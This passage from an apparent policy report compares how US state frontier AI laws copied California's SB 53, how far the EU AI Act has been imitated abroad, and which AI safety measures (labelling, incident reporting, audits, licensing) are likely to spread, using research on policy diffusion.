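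Illinois's main addition is an annual audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with its framework and other duties. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to the unredacted versions of what it publishes, though it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

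Levi and colleagues describe Illinois as going significantly further than the other two states, but the idea of requiring audits wasn't new. SB 1047 had included yearly audits, and MultiState notes that the first version of the RAISE Act required outside auditors before legislators removed the requirement. Illinois developers must keep the full audit report for as long as a model is in use "plus 5 years", the same period that New York's June 2025 text set for keeping safety plans. Illinois Representative Daniel Didech, who later became SB 315's chief House sponsor, had proposed audits in the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a broader bill that also covered chatbots.

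Illinois was the first state to enact the audit requirement, but another state had already drafted one. Researchers who compared SB 315 only with enacted laws would conclude that Illinois invented the requirement, when it probably revived an earlier proposal.

New York's amended act and Illinois's act also copied a weakness in California's law, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. That limit kept OpenAI's July 2026 hacking incident below California's reporting threshold, so a shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference.

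New York's June 2025 text was broader. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That text might well have covered the OpenAI incident. Adopting California's definition made New York's law more consistent with California's, but probably less likely to require a report of such an incident.

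### Copies that stalled

Other legislators borrowed California's text without success. Massachusetts's S.2630 reproduced its wording but stalled, even though Democrats control the state's government, as they do in the three states with frontier AI laws. Borrowed text and Democratic control were evidently not enough to pass the bill.

Michigan's HB 4668 has not become law either, and it is a weaker example of copying from SB 53. In July 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment named the Michigan, California and New York bills as the three most significant recent state proposals on frontier AI. Carnegie attributed their shift from legal liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Legislators in the three states may have drawn the same lesson from the veto of SB 1047, which would be a form of learning from a political failure.

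*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, presents the Massachusetts and Michigan bills alongside the three laws as signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks. The bills show that the idea had spread to more legislatures than a count of laws would suggest. But AEI still found only three states with such laws in October 2026, so it is easier to show consensus among the people who draft these bills than among legislatures.

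Illinois also had bills that copied California's law and failed. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), known as HB 4799, used the title of California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It also included its own version of CalCompute, California's plan for a public computing cluster, and named it "ILCompute". The House referred the bill to the Rules Committee on 6 February 2026 and took no further action. Another bill, SB 3261, repeated California's introductory findings almost word for word, including a prediction that smaller companies' models might one day require further legislation.

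SB 315 dropped the computing cluster and added the audits and New York's registration system. Whether a bill passes also depends on its sponsors and timing, so these changes may not be why SB 315 passed. But Illinois legislators had a near-copy of California's law for months and chose to pass a different bill.

They also had at least one other model. A separate frontier AI bill from the Illinois General Assembly would have let some developers meet part of its requirements by agreeing to follow the EU AI Act's safety and security requirements or signing an agreement with a federal agency. SB 315 accepts equivalent federal rules but has no such option for European rules.

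### Why legislators copied

The best-supported explanation for New York's amendments is a wish for uniform rules. Illinois's reasons are harder to establish. But copying saved its drafters a lot of work, and the audits suggest they saw a weakness in California's approach.

#### Learning

Neither state could have learned much from SB 53's results. California's law took effect after Hochul had agreed to most of its wording, and it had been in force for less than five months when Illinois's House voted.

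Legislators could have learned from the politics instead. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed the milder SB 53 a year later, which showed that a governor with many AI companies in his state could accept a law based on transparency. By the time Illinois legislators acted, Anthropic had also published a framework written for SB 53, which gave the legislators some evidence that a developer could comply. These events were useful for judging what could pass and how companies would respond, but they didn't show that SB 53 made AI safer.

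Legislators could also judge the law's design without waiting for results. In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits address this problem. There is no clear evidence that the criticism influenced the Illinois bill, but legislators could have reached the same view by reading SB 53.

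#### Emulation

The copied mistakes in Illinois's registration section suggest that its drafters trusted New York's text enough not to check it closely. This is consistent with emulation, but the drafters may simply have been rushed, since the bill passed both chambers within 18 days of its first substantive amendment.

The Republican statement identifies California and New York as the sources but gives no reason for using them, so it doesn't settle whether Illinois simply imitated them. Illinois's changes are evidence that it didn't, because legislators who only wanted to look like California could have passed HB 4799.

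#### Uniform rules

Hochul's memo asked for more specific obligations. New York legislators could have written these themselves, so using California's wording suggests that consistency with California's law mattered too. Davis Wright Tremaine also describes the amendments as addressing her concerns by aligning the two laws.

Similar laws suit developers, which can write one framework for all three states. Competition for investment may also have played a part. New York cut its maximum fines by 90% and dropped its ban on releasing models that were too risky, perhaps because it worried that much tougher rules than California's would drive investment away. But developers could benefit from similar laws without having asked for them, and the official statements don't mention any company threatening to leave.

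Lawyers disagree about how similar the three states' laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, stresses the differences and calls New York's law another unique state standard.

Both descriptions are reasonable, because the laws have similar rules on what a framework should cover but differ on reporting deadlines, registration and audits. A developer can satisfy all three by meeting the strictest version of each duty. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to do this wherever they operate. Illinois's audit requirement could therefore affect developers' practices well beyond the state, even if no other legislature copies it.

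#### Advocacy groups

SB 53's sponsors may have carried ideas between states, much as TeachAI did for school guidance, but the evidence is thin. A blog post, anintent's *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits*, quotes Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors. He complained that AI companies "grade their own homework", a situation that SB 315's audits would change. This shows that the group took an interest in Illinois, but not that it wrote any of the bill.

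The groups' drafts and emails would be better evidence. If an advocacy group had sent legislators in several states a document containing the Illinois audit section, the group would be partly responsible for the similarities between those states' bills. If Didech's staff took the section straight from New York's original bill, New York would have influenced Illinois more directly.

#### Federal inaction

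Commentators often explain the state laws as a response to Congress not having passed a frontier AI law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as a test bed in the absence of federal action, and McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026) makes a similar point about Illinois. The laws support this reading, since all three let federal incident-reporting rules replace the state's own if the federal rules are at least as strict. Illinois also requires the federal rules to include outside audits.

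Federal inaction can explain why state legislators wanted to act. But it was the same in all 50 states, so it can't explain why only three passed frontier AI laws. It also can't explain why those laws share so much text.

Federal opposition may have mattered more to the wording. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as President Trump's order against state AI laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* calls it the first major state AI law to pass despite that order. The White House's main complaint was that companies would face different rules in every state, and that complaint applied less to a New York law that closely matched California's. But Hochul's memo gives a different reason, and her negotiations with legislators may have been well under way before Trump signed the order.

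## Has the EU AI Act been copied outside Europe?

Governments outside Europe have copied only parts of the EU AI Act. South Korea and Vietnam have passed general AI laws that share important features with it, and Brazil's Senate has approved a similar bill. But many other governments have chosen lighter rules or none. Even the South Korean law, the closest match on general-purpose models, has no outright bans and only small fines.

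### What makes a Brussels effect likely

The law professor Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules abroad the Brussels effect. In its de jure form, foreign governments pass laws modelled on the EU's. In its de facto form, companies apply EU rules to what they sell elsewhere, even though local law doesn't require it.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, influenced both other countries' laws and how companies treat users outside Europe. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) reports that six countries, including Japan and Argentina, soon adopted similar rules. It also cites a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users the GDPR rights to delete their data and to take it to another service.

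Siegmann and Anderljung set out five conditions that make the de facto form more likely:

- The EU market is large, and the companies that serve it also sell elsewhere.
- EU rules are stricter than other countries' rules in at least some ways.
- EU officials have the expertise to write workable rules and the capacity to enforce them.
- Few buyers switch to something else when compliance raises prices or lowers quality.
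- It is expensive to make a separate version for other markets.

A company that stays in the EU has to decide whether to sell its EU version everywhere. In simplified symbols, it will do so if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is what the EU version would earn outside the EU, and V₁ is the running cost of keeping it compliant there. R₂ and V₂ are the corresponding figures for a separate version. F is the fixed cost of making the separate version meet other countries' rules, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions.

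Suppose a hiring tool would earn 100 outside the EU if sold there in a separate version, and 97 if sold in the slower EU version. V₁ is 2, and V₂ and F are zero. If D is 8, the EU version nets 97 − 2 = 95 and the separate version nets 100 − 8 = 92, so the company sells the EU version everywhere. If the versions differ only in a notice that is easy to remove, D might be 1. The separate version then nets 100 − 1 = 99, so the company keeps both.

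The de jure form can arise in several ways. A government may copy an EU law after seeing good results (learning) or because it trusts the EU to write good laws (emulation). The EU can also promote its rules in international bodies or attach conditions to trade, which would be coercion. Companies that already follow EU rules may lobby for them at home so that local rivals face the same costs.

### The 2022 predictions

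Siegmann and Anderljung published their predictions three months before ChatGPT's release. They worked from the European Commission's 2021 draft, which had no specific duties for general-purpose models.

| Prediction in 2022 | Record to early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will apply many high-risk duties worldwide for medical devices, machinery and perhaps hiring tools, but probably not for credit scoring or government uses | The EU has postponed these duties until at least December 2027 | Too early to score |
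| Companies will apply some EU rules for general-purpose models worldwide, especially if the final Act covers them | The Act does cover them, but developers already followed some of the same practices | Plausible but unproven |
| Notices that users are dealing with AI will have a weak worldwide effect | Notices have spread, but other governments have also asked for them | Unproven |
| The Act's bans will probably have little effect on products elsewhere | There is no clear sign of an effect | Right so far |
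| The rules for high-risk systems may become a model for foreign laws | Vietnam's law and Brazil's bill have a high-risk category, and South Korea has a lighter equivalent | Partly right |
| Smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU are the likeliest to copy it | South Korea and Vietnam have similar laws, but Japan and Switzerland chose other approaches | Mixed |
| China is likelier to borrow from the EU than the US federal government is | The United States has no comparable federal law, and China wrote its own rules for generative AI before the EU adopted the Act | Right about the United States, unproven for China |
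| Some US states may adopt similar rules | Colorado repealed its law on AI decisions before it took effect, and the frontier AI laws grew mainly out of California's own bills | Little sign of it so far |

Many of these predictions contain words such as "plausibly" and "perhaps", which makes them hard to prove wrong. Siegmann and Anderljung made firmer predictions about US federal law and high-risk products, but because the Act has been delayed, only the one about federal law can be judged so far.

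The EU could easily get credit for other governments' policies on telling users when they are dealing with AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an expert who said that chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. The expert attributed this to a recommendation from Chile's consumer agency, although it looks like a de facto Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung had already warned that an older Californian law on disclosing bots might deserve more credit for such notices than the EU.

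### The main candidates for legal copying

#### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which passed a few months after the EU AI Act, sets special duties for "high-impact" systems, much as the EU law does for high-risk ones.

The stronger evidence of borrowing is how the act decides which general-purpose models it covers. Schwab and colleagues found legal or official definitions of such models in 17 jurisdictions. In 15 of them, a model is covered if it fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea also use a capability trigger and let an authority designate a model. This combination is unusual enough to suggest that South Korea's drafters had studied the EU's text, though they could have arrived at it independently, especially since American proposals also used computing-power thresholds.

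South Korea's law leaves out much of what makes the EU Act demanding. In an analysis for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, Anda Bologa explains that developers of high-impact systems must file a risk review with the science ministry, but outside certification is optional. The EU requires much more before a high-risk system goes on sale. South Korea also has no equivalent of the EU's bans on practices such as social scoring. Its fines are small and currently suspended, while the EU's can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

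Schwab and colleagues say in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires model developers to evaluate their models, but in their detailed findings they list South Korea's act as requiring this. They clearly state that the act has no channel for reporting serious incidents. In mid-2026, officials were consulting on a rule for the most powerful models that might partly fill that gap.

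#### Vietnam

Vietnam's law took effect in March 2026 and was the first comprehensive AI law in force in Southeast Asia, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). It regulates AI by level of risk, and Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* reports that a government decree puts 46 systems in the highest category.

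Vietnam's AI law, printed in English in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)*, defines an AI system in almost the same terms as the EU Act. Both describe a machine-based system that can adapt after deployment and infers how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. But this is weak evidence that Vietnam copied the EU, because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has nearly the same definition. Vietnam and the EU could both have taken it from there.

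Both laws define a "provider" as whoever puts a system on the market under its own name or trademark, and a "deployer" as whoever uses a system under its control for more than personal purposes. These shared definitions are more revealing than a shared description of the technology because they divide responsibility between companies in the same way.

Vietnam's drafters also made changes. They defined "developer" separately from "provider" and did not define a general-purpose model. Their definition of a serious incident covers events that have caused or are likely to cause significant damage, whereas the EU's requires actual harm. Vietnam's definition also extends to public order.

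The law is also meant to help Vietnam's AI industry. Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2)* describes measures on computing infrastructure, technological sovereignty and support for businesses.

#### Brazil

If it passed, Brazil's bill would be closer to the EU Act than South Korea's law is. It sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, much like the EU's categories. The Senate approved the bill in late 2024, but according to Bologa, industry opposition had weakened some of the high-risk provisions by then.

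The bill then stalled in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the Chamber's president put off a vote until he could reach an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The bill was still in the Chamber in November. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) describes a provision that would make AI developers pay copyright holders, which goes further than the EU Act.

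Brazil's judicial and electoral authorities have issued some binding AI rules, including one that requires courts to report certain incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. A count of general AI laws would miss these rules, and a count of bills similar to the EU AI Act would overstate how far Brazil has gone in regulating AI.

#### Japan

Japan's law is the clearest case of a general AI law that rejects the EU's approach. It has no penalties for companies and leaves the detailed rules to guidance.

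This guidance may still have considerable force. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Developers that want to sell generative AI to the government must also meet its testing requirements. Japan could therefore end up with some of the same practices as the EU without similar legislation.

#### Other countries

Bologa says that Peru has two AI laws that echo the EU's approach, but that analysts doubt Peru can enforce them. Schwab and colleagues found that Peru's rules on general-purpose AI include prohibitions but nothing on risk assessment, testing or incident reporting.

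Chile's government proposed a law that one expert described as closely modelled on the EU Act. Academics, companies and campaigners opposed it at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Kenya and Nigeria have also drafted duties for AI providers but not enacted them. In 2022, Canadian legislators began work on a bill similar to the EU Act, but an expert interviewed in 2026 did not expect Canada to adopt general AI regulation.

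Norway and Switzerland, which are both outside the EU, have responded to the Act differently. Norway is incorporating it into national law. Its decision is much less voluntary than one by Vietnam or Brazil, because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market. Switzerland is instead making limited changes to existing laws. The Act already applies to Swiss companies that sell AI in the EU, which gives Switzerland less reason to pass a copy.

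The evidence that the EU influenced South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil comes mostly from the content of their legislative texts. Drafting records or speeches in which legislators named the Act as their model would be better evidence. Without them, it is hard to tell how much each country took directly from the EU and how much came through the OECD or another country's law.

### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

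Schwab and colleagues looked beyond these candidates to 20 "AI middle powers", which they define as places that matter to AI governance but host no developer of the most advanced models. The sample includes the EU, France and Germany but excludes the United States and China. Five researchers searched for laws, guidance, strategies and bills relevant to general-purpose AI up to 30 July 2026. They recorded who had to do what under each provision and asked outside experts to check the results for every jurisdiction.

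A study of 20 jurisdictions found 101 relevant documents with 382 provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting and detecting harmful uses, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the jurisdictions covered at least three of these subjects. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and about half the jurisdictions had no binding instrument of their own that applied to general-purpose AI.

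The gap was widest for testing. Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, only six were binding. Most let organisations assess themselves, and few said what result would count as a failure. Only the EU and South Korea had economy-wide duties in force for AI providers to assess risks. No jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU had a binding duty for providers to report serious AI incidents.

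This suggests that many governments share the EU's interest in these subjects, but few impose the same duties. Schwab and colleagues also found that governments had taken up the EU's idea of high-risk systems more readily than its separate category for general-purpose models, which no other jurisdiction had adopted by name. That is a problem for AI safety because the duties to assess severe risks from the most capable models belong to the general-purpose category.

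The study's method favors the EU, as the researchers acknowledge, because they based their definitions partly on the EU Act and then measured every jurisdiction against them. They also chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages don't describe the whole world, and because the study omits Vietnam, it can't serve as a complete list of general AI laws.

### Similar strategies, different sources

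National AI strategies look more alike than AI laws do. Faveri and Bhasin compared national strategies and found near-universal support for AI research and ethical AI. They searched 205 countries and territories and identified 95 with a strategy. After dropping documents that were unavailable or not in English, they coded 74 strategies for goals, methods and principles, then tracked how often each one appeared from year to year.

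Fifty-nine of the 74 strategies included the goal of becoming an AI leader, but fewer than 30 focused on legislation and regulation. Many more governments therefore wanted a strong AI industry than wanted a law like the EU's.

The dates are another reason to doubt that the EU Act contributed much to the agreement on ethics. 49 countries had already published strategies by the end of 2020, and the Commission didn't propose the Act until 2021. Earlier EU guidelines on AI ethics may have had some influence, but so may the OECD's principles or common sense.

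Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with those of three regional groups. African countries' strategies matched their regional strategy, the African Union's, most closely. EU countries' strategies matched the EU's on economic goals and regulation but gave less attention to diversity and inclusion. These matches measure convergence, so they don't prove that the African Union influenced its members, but they suggest that researchers looking for foreign influence on an African AI law should look beyond the EU Act.

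### Why there are few close copies

Bologa argues that the Act is too complicated and expensive to be an attractive template. It combines product-safety checks, protections for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law, which even EU lawyers find hard to interpret. Companies also have to pay for much of the compliance work before they can sell anything. The Commission estimated that the draft would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it commissioned gave a figure as high as 17%.

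South Korea fits this explanation because its legislators kept a category of sensitive systems but dropped most of the costly pre-launch checks. Bologa adds that the EU moved before international bodies had agreed on an approach, and that many governments see more benefit than risk in AI. But she was writing before Vietnam's law took effect, and whether there are "few" imitators depends on the definition of imitation. Hardly any countries qualify if they must copy the bans, the checks and the fines, but several do if a risk-based law with EU-style definitions is enough.

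Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks a theory called experimentalist governance explains the spread of AI policy better than the idea that other governments imitate the EU. In this theory, governments facing the same uncertain problem try different policies, watch one another's results and copy selectively. No government sets the standard for the rest, and the EU also learns from others. Crum argues that the theory suits AI better than privacy, because governments already had long experience with privacy law but don't yet know which AI rules will work. He adds that the Act leaves many details open, so there is less of a finished standard to copy.

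The selective borrowing in South Korea and Vietnam fits Crum's account, but the learning that is also part of his account is largely missing so far. Neither country could have judged the EU's high-risk duties by their results, because they still haven't taken effect. When the EU changed course, Crum describes pressure from the US government and from European companies and politicians, which is different from learning that another country's rules worked better. His article argues about what is likely. He wrote it before there was much evidence, and he says it was too early for a test.

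The EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology companies treat competitors, has had more influence abroad than the AI Act. This suggests that governments haven't simply lost interest in European rules. *The Diffusion of Digital Competition Regulation*, a University of California dissertation, traces similar proposals through Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, South Africa and Australia, and finds that the EU's law has become a global template. Developing countries often made their versions stricter, with lower thresholds for coverage and higher penalties.

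Who bears the cost of compliance may explain part of the difference. Rules for the largest platforms fall mostly on a few foreign companies, while rules for high-risk AI also apply to local hospitals, employers and start-ups.

### What competition between countries predicts

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) expect governments to use AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property to promote their national interests, while companies try to shape the rules in their own favour. Both have to weigh the risks of regulatory arbitrage, where companies move their work to the country whose rules suit them best, and fragmentation, where every country has different rules and selling across borders becomes expensive.

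A government that worries mainly about arbitrage has a reason to keep its rules light or agree on common ones with its rivals, while one that worries about fragmentation has a reason to align with a large market such as the EU. Lancieri and colleagues think these incentives could produce clubs of countries with similar interests, though they also expect conflicts of interest to push some countries towards isolation. They support the argument with examples from older fields, such as cloud computing and competition policy, but don't test it on AI laws.

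Competition won't necessarily weaken AI rules, because a government can also gain from strict rules if they fall mainly on foreign companies that don't want to lose its market, as the stricter versions of the Digital Markets Act suggest. The argument therefore best supports a prediction that governments will copy the EU Act selectively, keeping the parts that help their companies sell abroad or win customers' trust and dropping the parts that would cost local companies the most.

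South Korea is a good example of this. Its law borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency but omits the expensive checks, and it comes with tax breaks and research funding for domestic AI companies. Vietnam's science ministry is likewise developing risk-based rules while encouraging foreign companies to invest in research and AI infrastructure, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam strengthens legal framework to promote AI cooperation and investment*.

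Crum's theory also predicts selective copying, so these cases don't settle which explanation is right. Governments that are learning should drop whatever worked badly elsewhere, while governments that are competing should drop whatever is costly at home, even before anyone knows how well it works. South Korea decided before there were any results, which points towards competition, although its legislators may have thought the EU's checks were unnecessary.

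Competition could also make smaller countries reluctant to copy the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues observe that middle powers have to govern models built by foreign companies that they can't license or tax. If one such country alone adopted strict duties, a developer would lose little by delaying its models there. Developers have delayed or withheld some models even in the EU, which is a larger market.

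### Do developers follow the EU's code worldwide?

For AI safety, whether companies apply the Act's requirements outside the EU (its de facto spread) matters more than how many countries copy it, because a few companies build the most capable models and sell them almost everywhere. If those companies changed their models to satisfy the EU, people in countries with no AI law would benefit too.

The main route is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to help show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers risks such as major accidents, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter includes tests of human uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than without it.

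Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of the code's reach. In 2025 Iradukunda argued that the code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market would cost too much. In 2026 Christoph argued that AI compliance is easier to divide by market than data protection was, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to European customers.

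Each view is probably right about a different part of the code. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, removing that training for other markets would mean maintaining two models for almost no commercial gain. In the formula above, D is high and R₂ is hardly larger than R₁. The developer also needs to run a safety test only once, and the findings apply wherever it releases the model. But a developer can easily limit its reporting to the EU's AI Office, so it has no strong reason to send the same information to regulators in Kenya or Chile. Christoph accepts that frontier models could be an exception if the EU's requirements eventually force changes to the models themselves.

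This reasoning makes a de facto effect plausible, but there is little direct evidence that the code has changed what developers do. OpenAI and Anthropic published safety frameworks before the code existed, and governments in Britain and the United States were already testing models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so a practice that spread worldwide after that date could be a response to either law or to neither.

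The best period to study is therefore the five months between August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, and the start of SB 53. A researcher could compare developers' safety reports from before and during those months, looking for tests that appear in the code but not in their earlier policies. Comparing developers that signed the code with those that didn't would also help, though the signers may have been more careful to begin with.

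The code binds only the developers that sign it, and Schwab and colleagues report that the EU has removed the Commission's power to give such codes general validity. Developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's own duties, which are much less detailed.

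## Which AI safety measures are likely to spread next?

Requirements to label AI-generated content and to report incidents are the measures most likely to be in force in more places by the end of 2028. Licensing, which requires developers to get a government's permission to release a model, is the least likely. At least one more US state will probably require developers to publish safety frameworks, while mandatory outside audits will probably take longer.

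These judgements are rough because researchers have struggled to predict how policies spread even with data on dozens of adoptions, and only three states have frontier AI laws.

### How well researchers have predicted diffusion

An event history model is useful for forecasting only if the causes of early adoptions also drive later ones. In *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, Mallinson and Jansa (2025) tested how stable the model's results are over time. They used 83 policies that at least 42 US states had adopted, on subjects from abortion to identity theft, and reran the same model on each policy as adoptions accumulated. They started with the fifth year in which any state adopted the policy, because the estimates varied greatly with less data.

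The estimated effect of neighbouring states changed a good deal until about 20 states had adopted a policy, then levelled off. Its statistical significance, the usual test of whether an effect could be due to chance, was much less stable. Neighbours had a significant effect at some point for only 22 of the 83 policies. For lotteries, the effect became significant early and stayed significant. For tougher shoplifting penalties, it was significant only once, near the start. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during trials, it became significant after 30 adopters, was no longer significant at 40, and was significant again at 48.

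One reason is that the states that adopt a policy early differ from those that adopt it later. Early adopters tend to have more money and better connections, while later ones respond more to public opinion and to the sense that everyone else has the policy. Mallinson ran into this problem with his 2018 study with A. Lee Hannah, which found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states. The effect disappeared when they repeated the work with more adoptions.

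The test was also easier than real forecasting because every policy in it eventually reached at least 42 states. A forecaster who sees three adoptions doesn't know whether the policy will spread that far or stop early. The Health Care Compact, an agreement between states that wanted control of federal health policy, had stopped at four conservative states when researchers wrote about it in 2016.

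*Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018) tests how well a statistical model can predict which state policies become national. The dataset contains 170 policies that began in the states, 81 of which became national through an act of Congress, a court ruling or a presidential order. The model used 40 yes-or-no facts about each policy, such as its subject, its era and whether its first adopters were rich or liberal. It predicted the outcome correctly 57% of the time, compared with 52% for guessing "no" every time.

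They also tried to predict how many states would adopt a policy before it became national. The average was about 25, but the numbers were spread almost evenly between one and 50. None of the 40 facts helped predict the number, and guessing 25 every time was more accurate than the model.

Their forecasts of timing looked more promising. Adoptions often follow an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off as few states remain. Connor and Clauset fitted such a curve to the first five states that allowed same-sex marriage. It gave a 39% chance that the policy would become national within two years of 2015, when the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide. The curve did about as well for controls on methamphetamine ingredients, but that forecast got worse when they added data from the next five states, because 15 more states then passed laws in a single year.

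Using the curve and all adoptions up to 2018, they forecast 2023 as the median year for both national legalisation of recreational marijuana and national "stand your ground" laws on self-defence. Neither happened by then. Each forecast had an even chance of being too early, so two misses are only weak evidence against the method. But the method is biased towards predicting national adoption. It estimates the number of states needed from policies that did become national, and so assumes that the new policy will too, although more than half of the 170 policies never did.

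### Traits that help a law to spread

A policy's content may predict its spread better than which states adopt it first. Todd Makse and Craig Volden tested this in 2011 on 27 criminal justice policies, using traits from sociologist Everett Rogers's work on how new ideas spread. Policies spread more readily if they were simple, had visible results and were easy to try out. Sean Nicholson-Crotty found in 2009 that policies spread fastest when they were simple and the public cared about them. On such policies, legislators have an electoral reason to act quickly and little need to wait for evidence from other states.

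The table scores the main AI safety measures on these four traits, from 0 (weak) to 2 (strong). For comparison, it also includes three kinds of law that have already had a chance to spread.

| Law or measure | Simplicity | Visible results | Ease of trial | Public concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sexual deepfakes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Companion chatbot rules | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
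| Colorado's 2024 rules on discrimination | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Content labelling | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Incident reporting | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Published frameworks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Computing thresholds | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Outside audits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Institutes with legal powers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Licensing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Labelling scores well on visible results because anyone can see whether a video has a label. Licensing scores badly because its main benefit is preventing disasters, and legislators can't point to a disaster that was prevented. Licensing is also hard to try on a small scale, since a state needs a staff of experts before it can approve its first model. Incident reporting requires little more than a form, a deadline and an office to receive the reports, but the reports are usually confidential, so the results are harder for other states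 to see.

The scores are subjective, and the three comparison laws don't properly test them because it is easy to give a high score to a law already known to have spread. Connor and Clauset's findings are also a reason not to trust traits too much, although the traits they tested concerned a policy's subject and its first adopters, not how simple it was or whether its results were visible.

### How earlier AI laws fared

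The table below shows how many states first enacted each kind of law in each period. The dash marks a period outside the count.

| Kind of law | 2019–22 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to early July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | 2 | 3 | 15 | 8 | – |
| Companion chatbots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Broad rules on AI discrimination | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Colorado repealed its law |
| Frontier AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

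#### Deepfakes

California and Texas passed laws on election deepfakes in 2019, and no other state did for the next three years. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index counted five states with such laws before 2024 and 15 more in 2024. The consumer group Public Citizen counted 28 in total by the end of 2025.

A forecaster relying on the past adoption rate at the end of 2023 would have badly underestimated the number of new laws in 2024. In four years, three of the 48 states that could have followed had done so, a rate of about 1.6% per state per year. That rate implies less than one new law the next year, but states passed 15. Cheap generative AI and a presidential election had arrived together, and the forecaster could not have anticipated that from the rate in the quiet years.

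Laws against sexual deepfakes have spread even further. Virginia passed an early one in 2019, and by mid-2025 the political encyclopedia Ballotpedia counted 47 states with a law against some kind of deepfake. The federal Take It Down Act, enacted in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. These laws protect sympathetic victims and face almost no opposition.

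Election deepfake laws faced more legal trouble after enactment. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two that California had passed in 2024, so fewer than the 28 states that enacted such laws could enforce one.

#### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbot laws are the fastest-moving recent example. According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, legislators in 30 states were considering more than 60 chatbot bills by early 2026. By July, Babwah Brennen had counted 14 states that enacted a companion chatbot law that year. If all 14 were among those 30, nearly half the states that considered chatbot bills passed a companion chatbot law within one session.

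The number of states with chatbot laws from 2025 depends on the definition. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan list five (California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah), while Babwah Brennen's narrower category has two. Starting from five makes growth look slower, though still far faster than for frontier AI laws.

Gluck and colleagues link legislators' interest in regulating chatbots to court cases and to incidents in which chatbots allegedly encouraged young people to consider suicide. Six of the seven main chatbot bills they examined from 2025 required a notice that the user isn't talking to a human.

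#### Discrimination

Colorado's 2024 law, by contrast, did not spread, and the state later repealed it. Gluck and colleagues found that no state enacted anything similarly broad in 2025. Virginia came closest, but its governor vetoed the bill (HB 2094). Between the signing of Colorado's law and the end of 2025, the other 49 states went a combined total of about 80 state-years without copying it.

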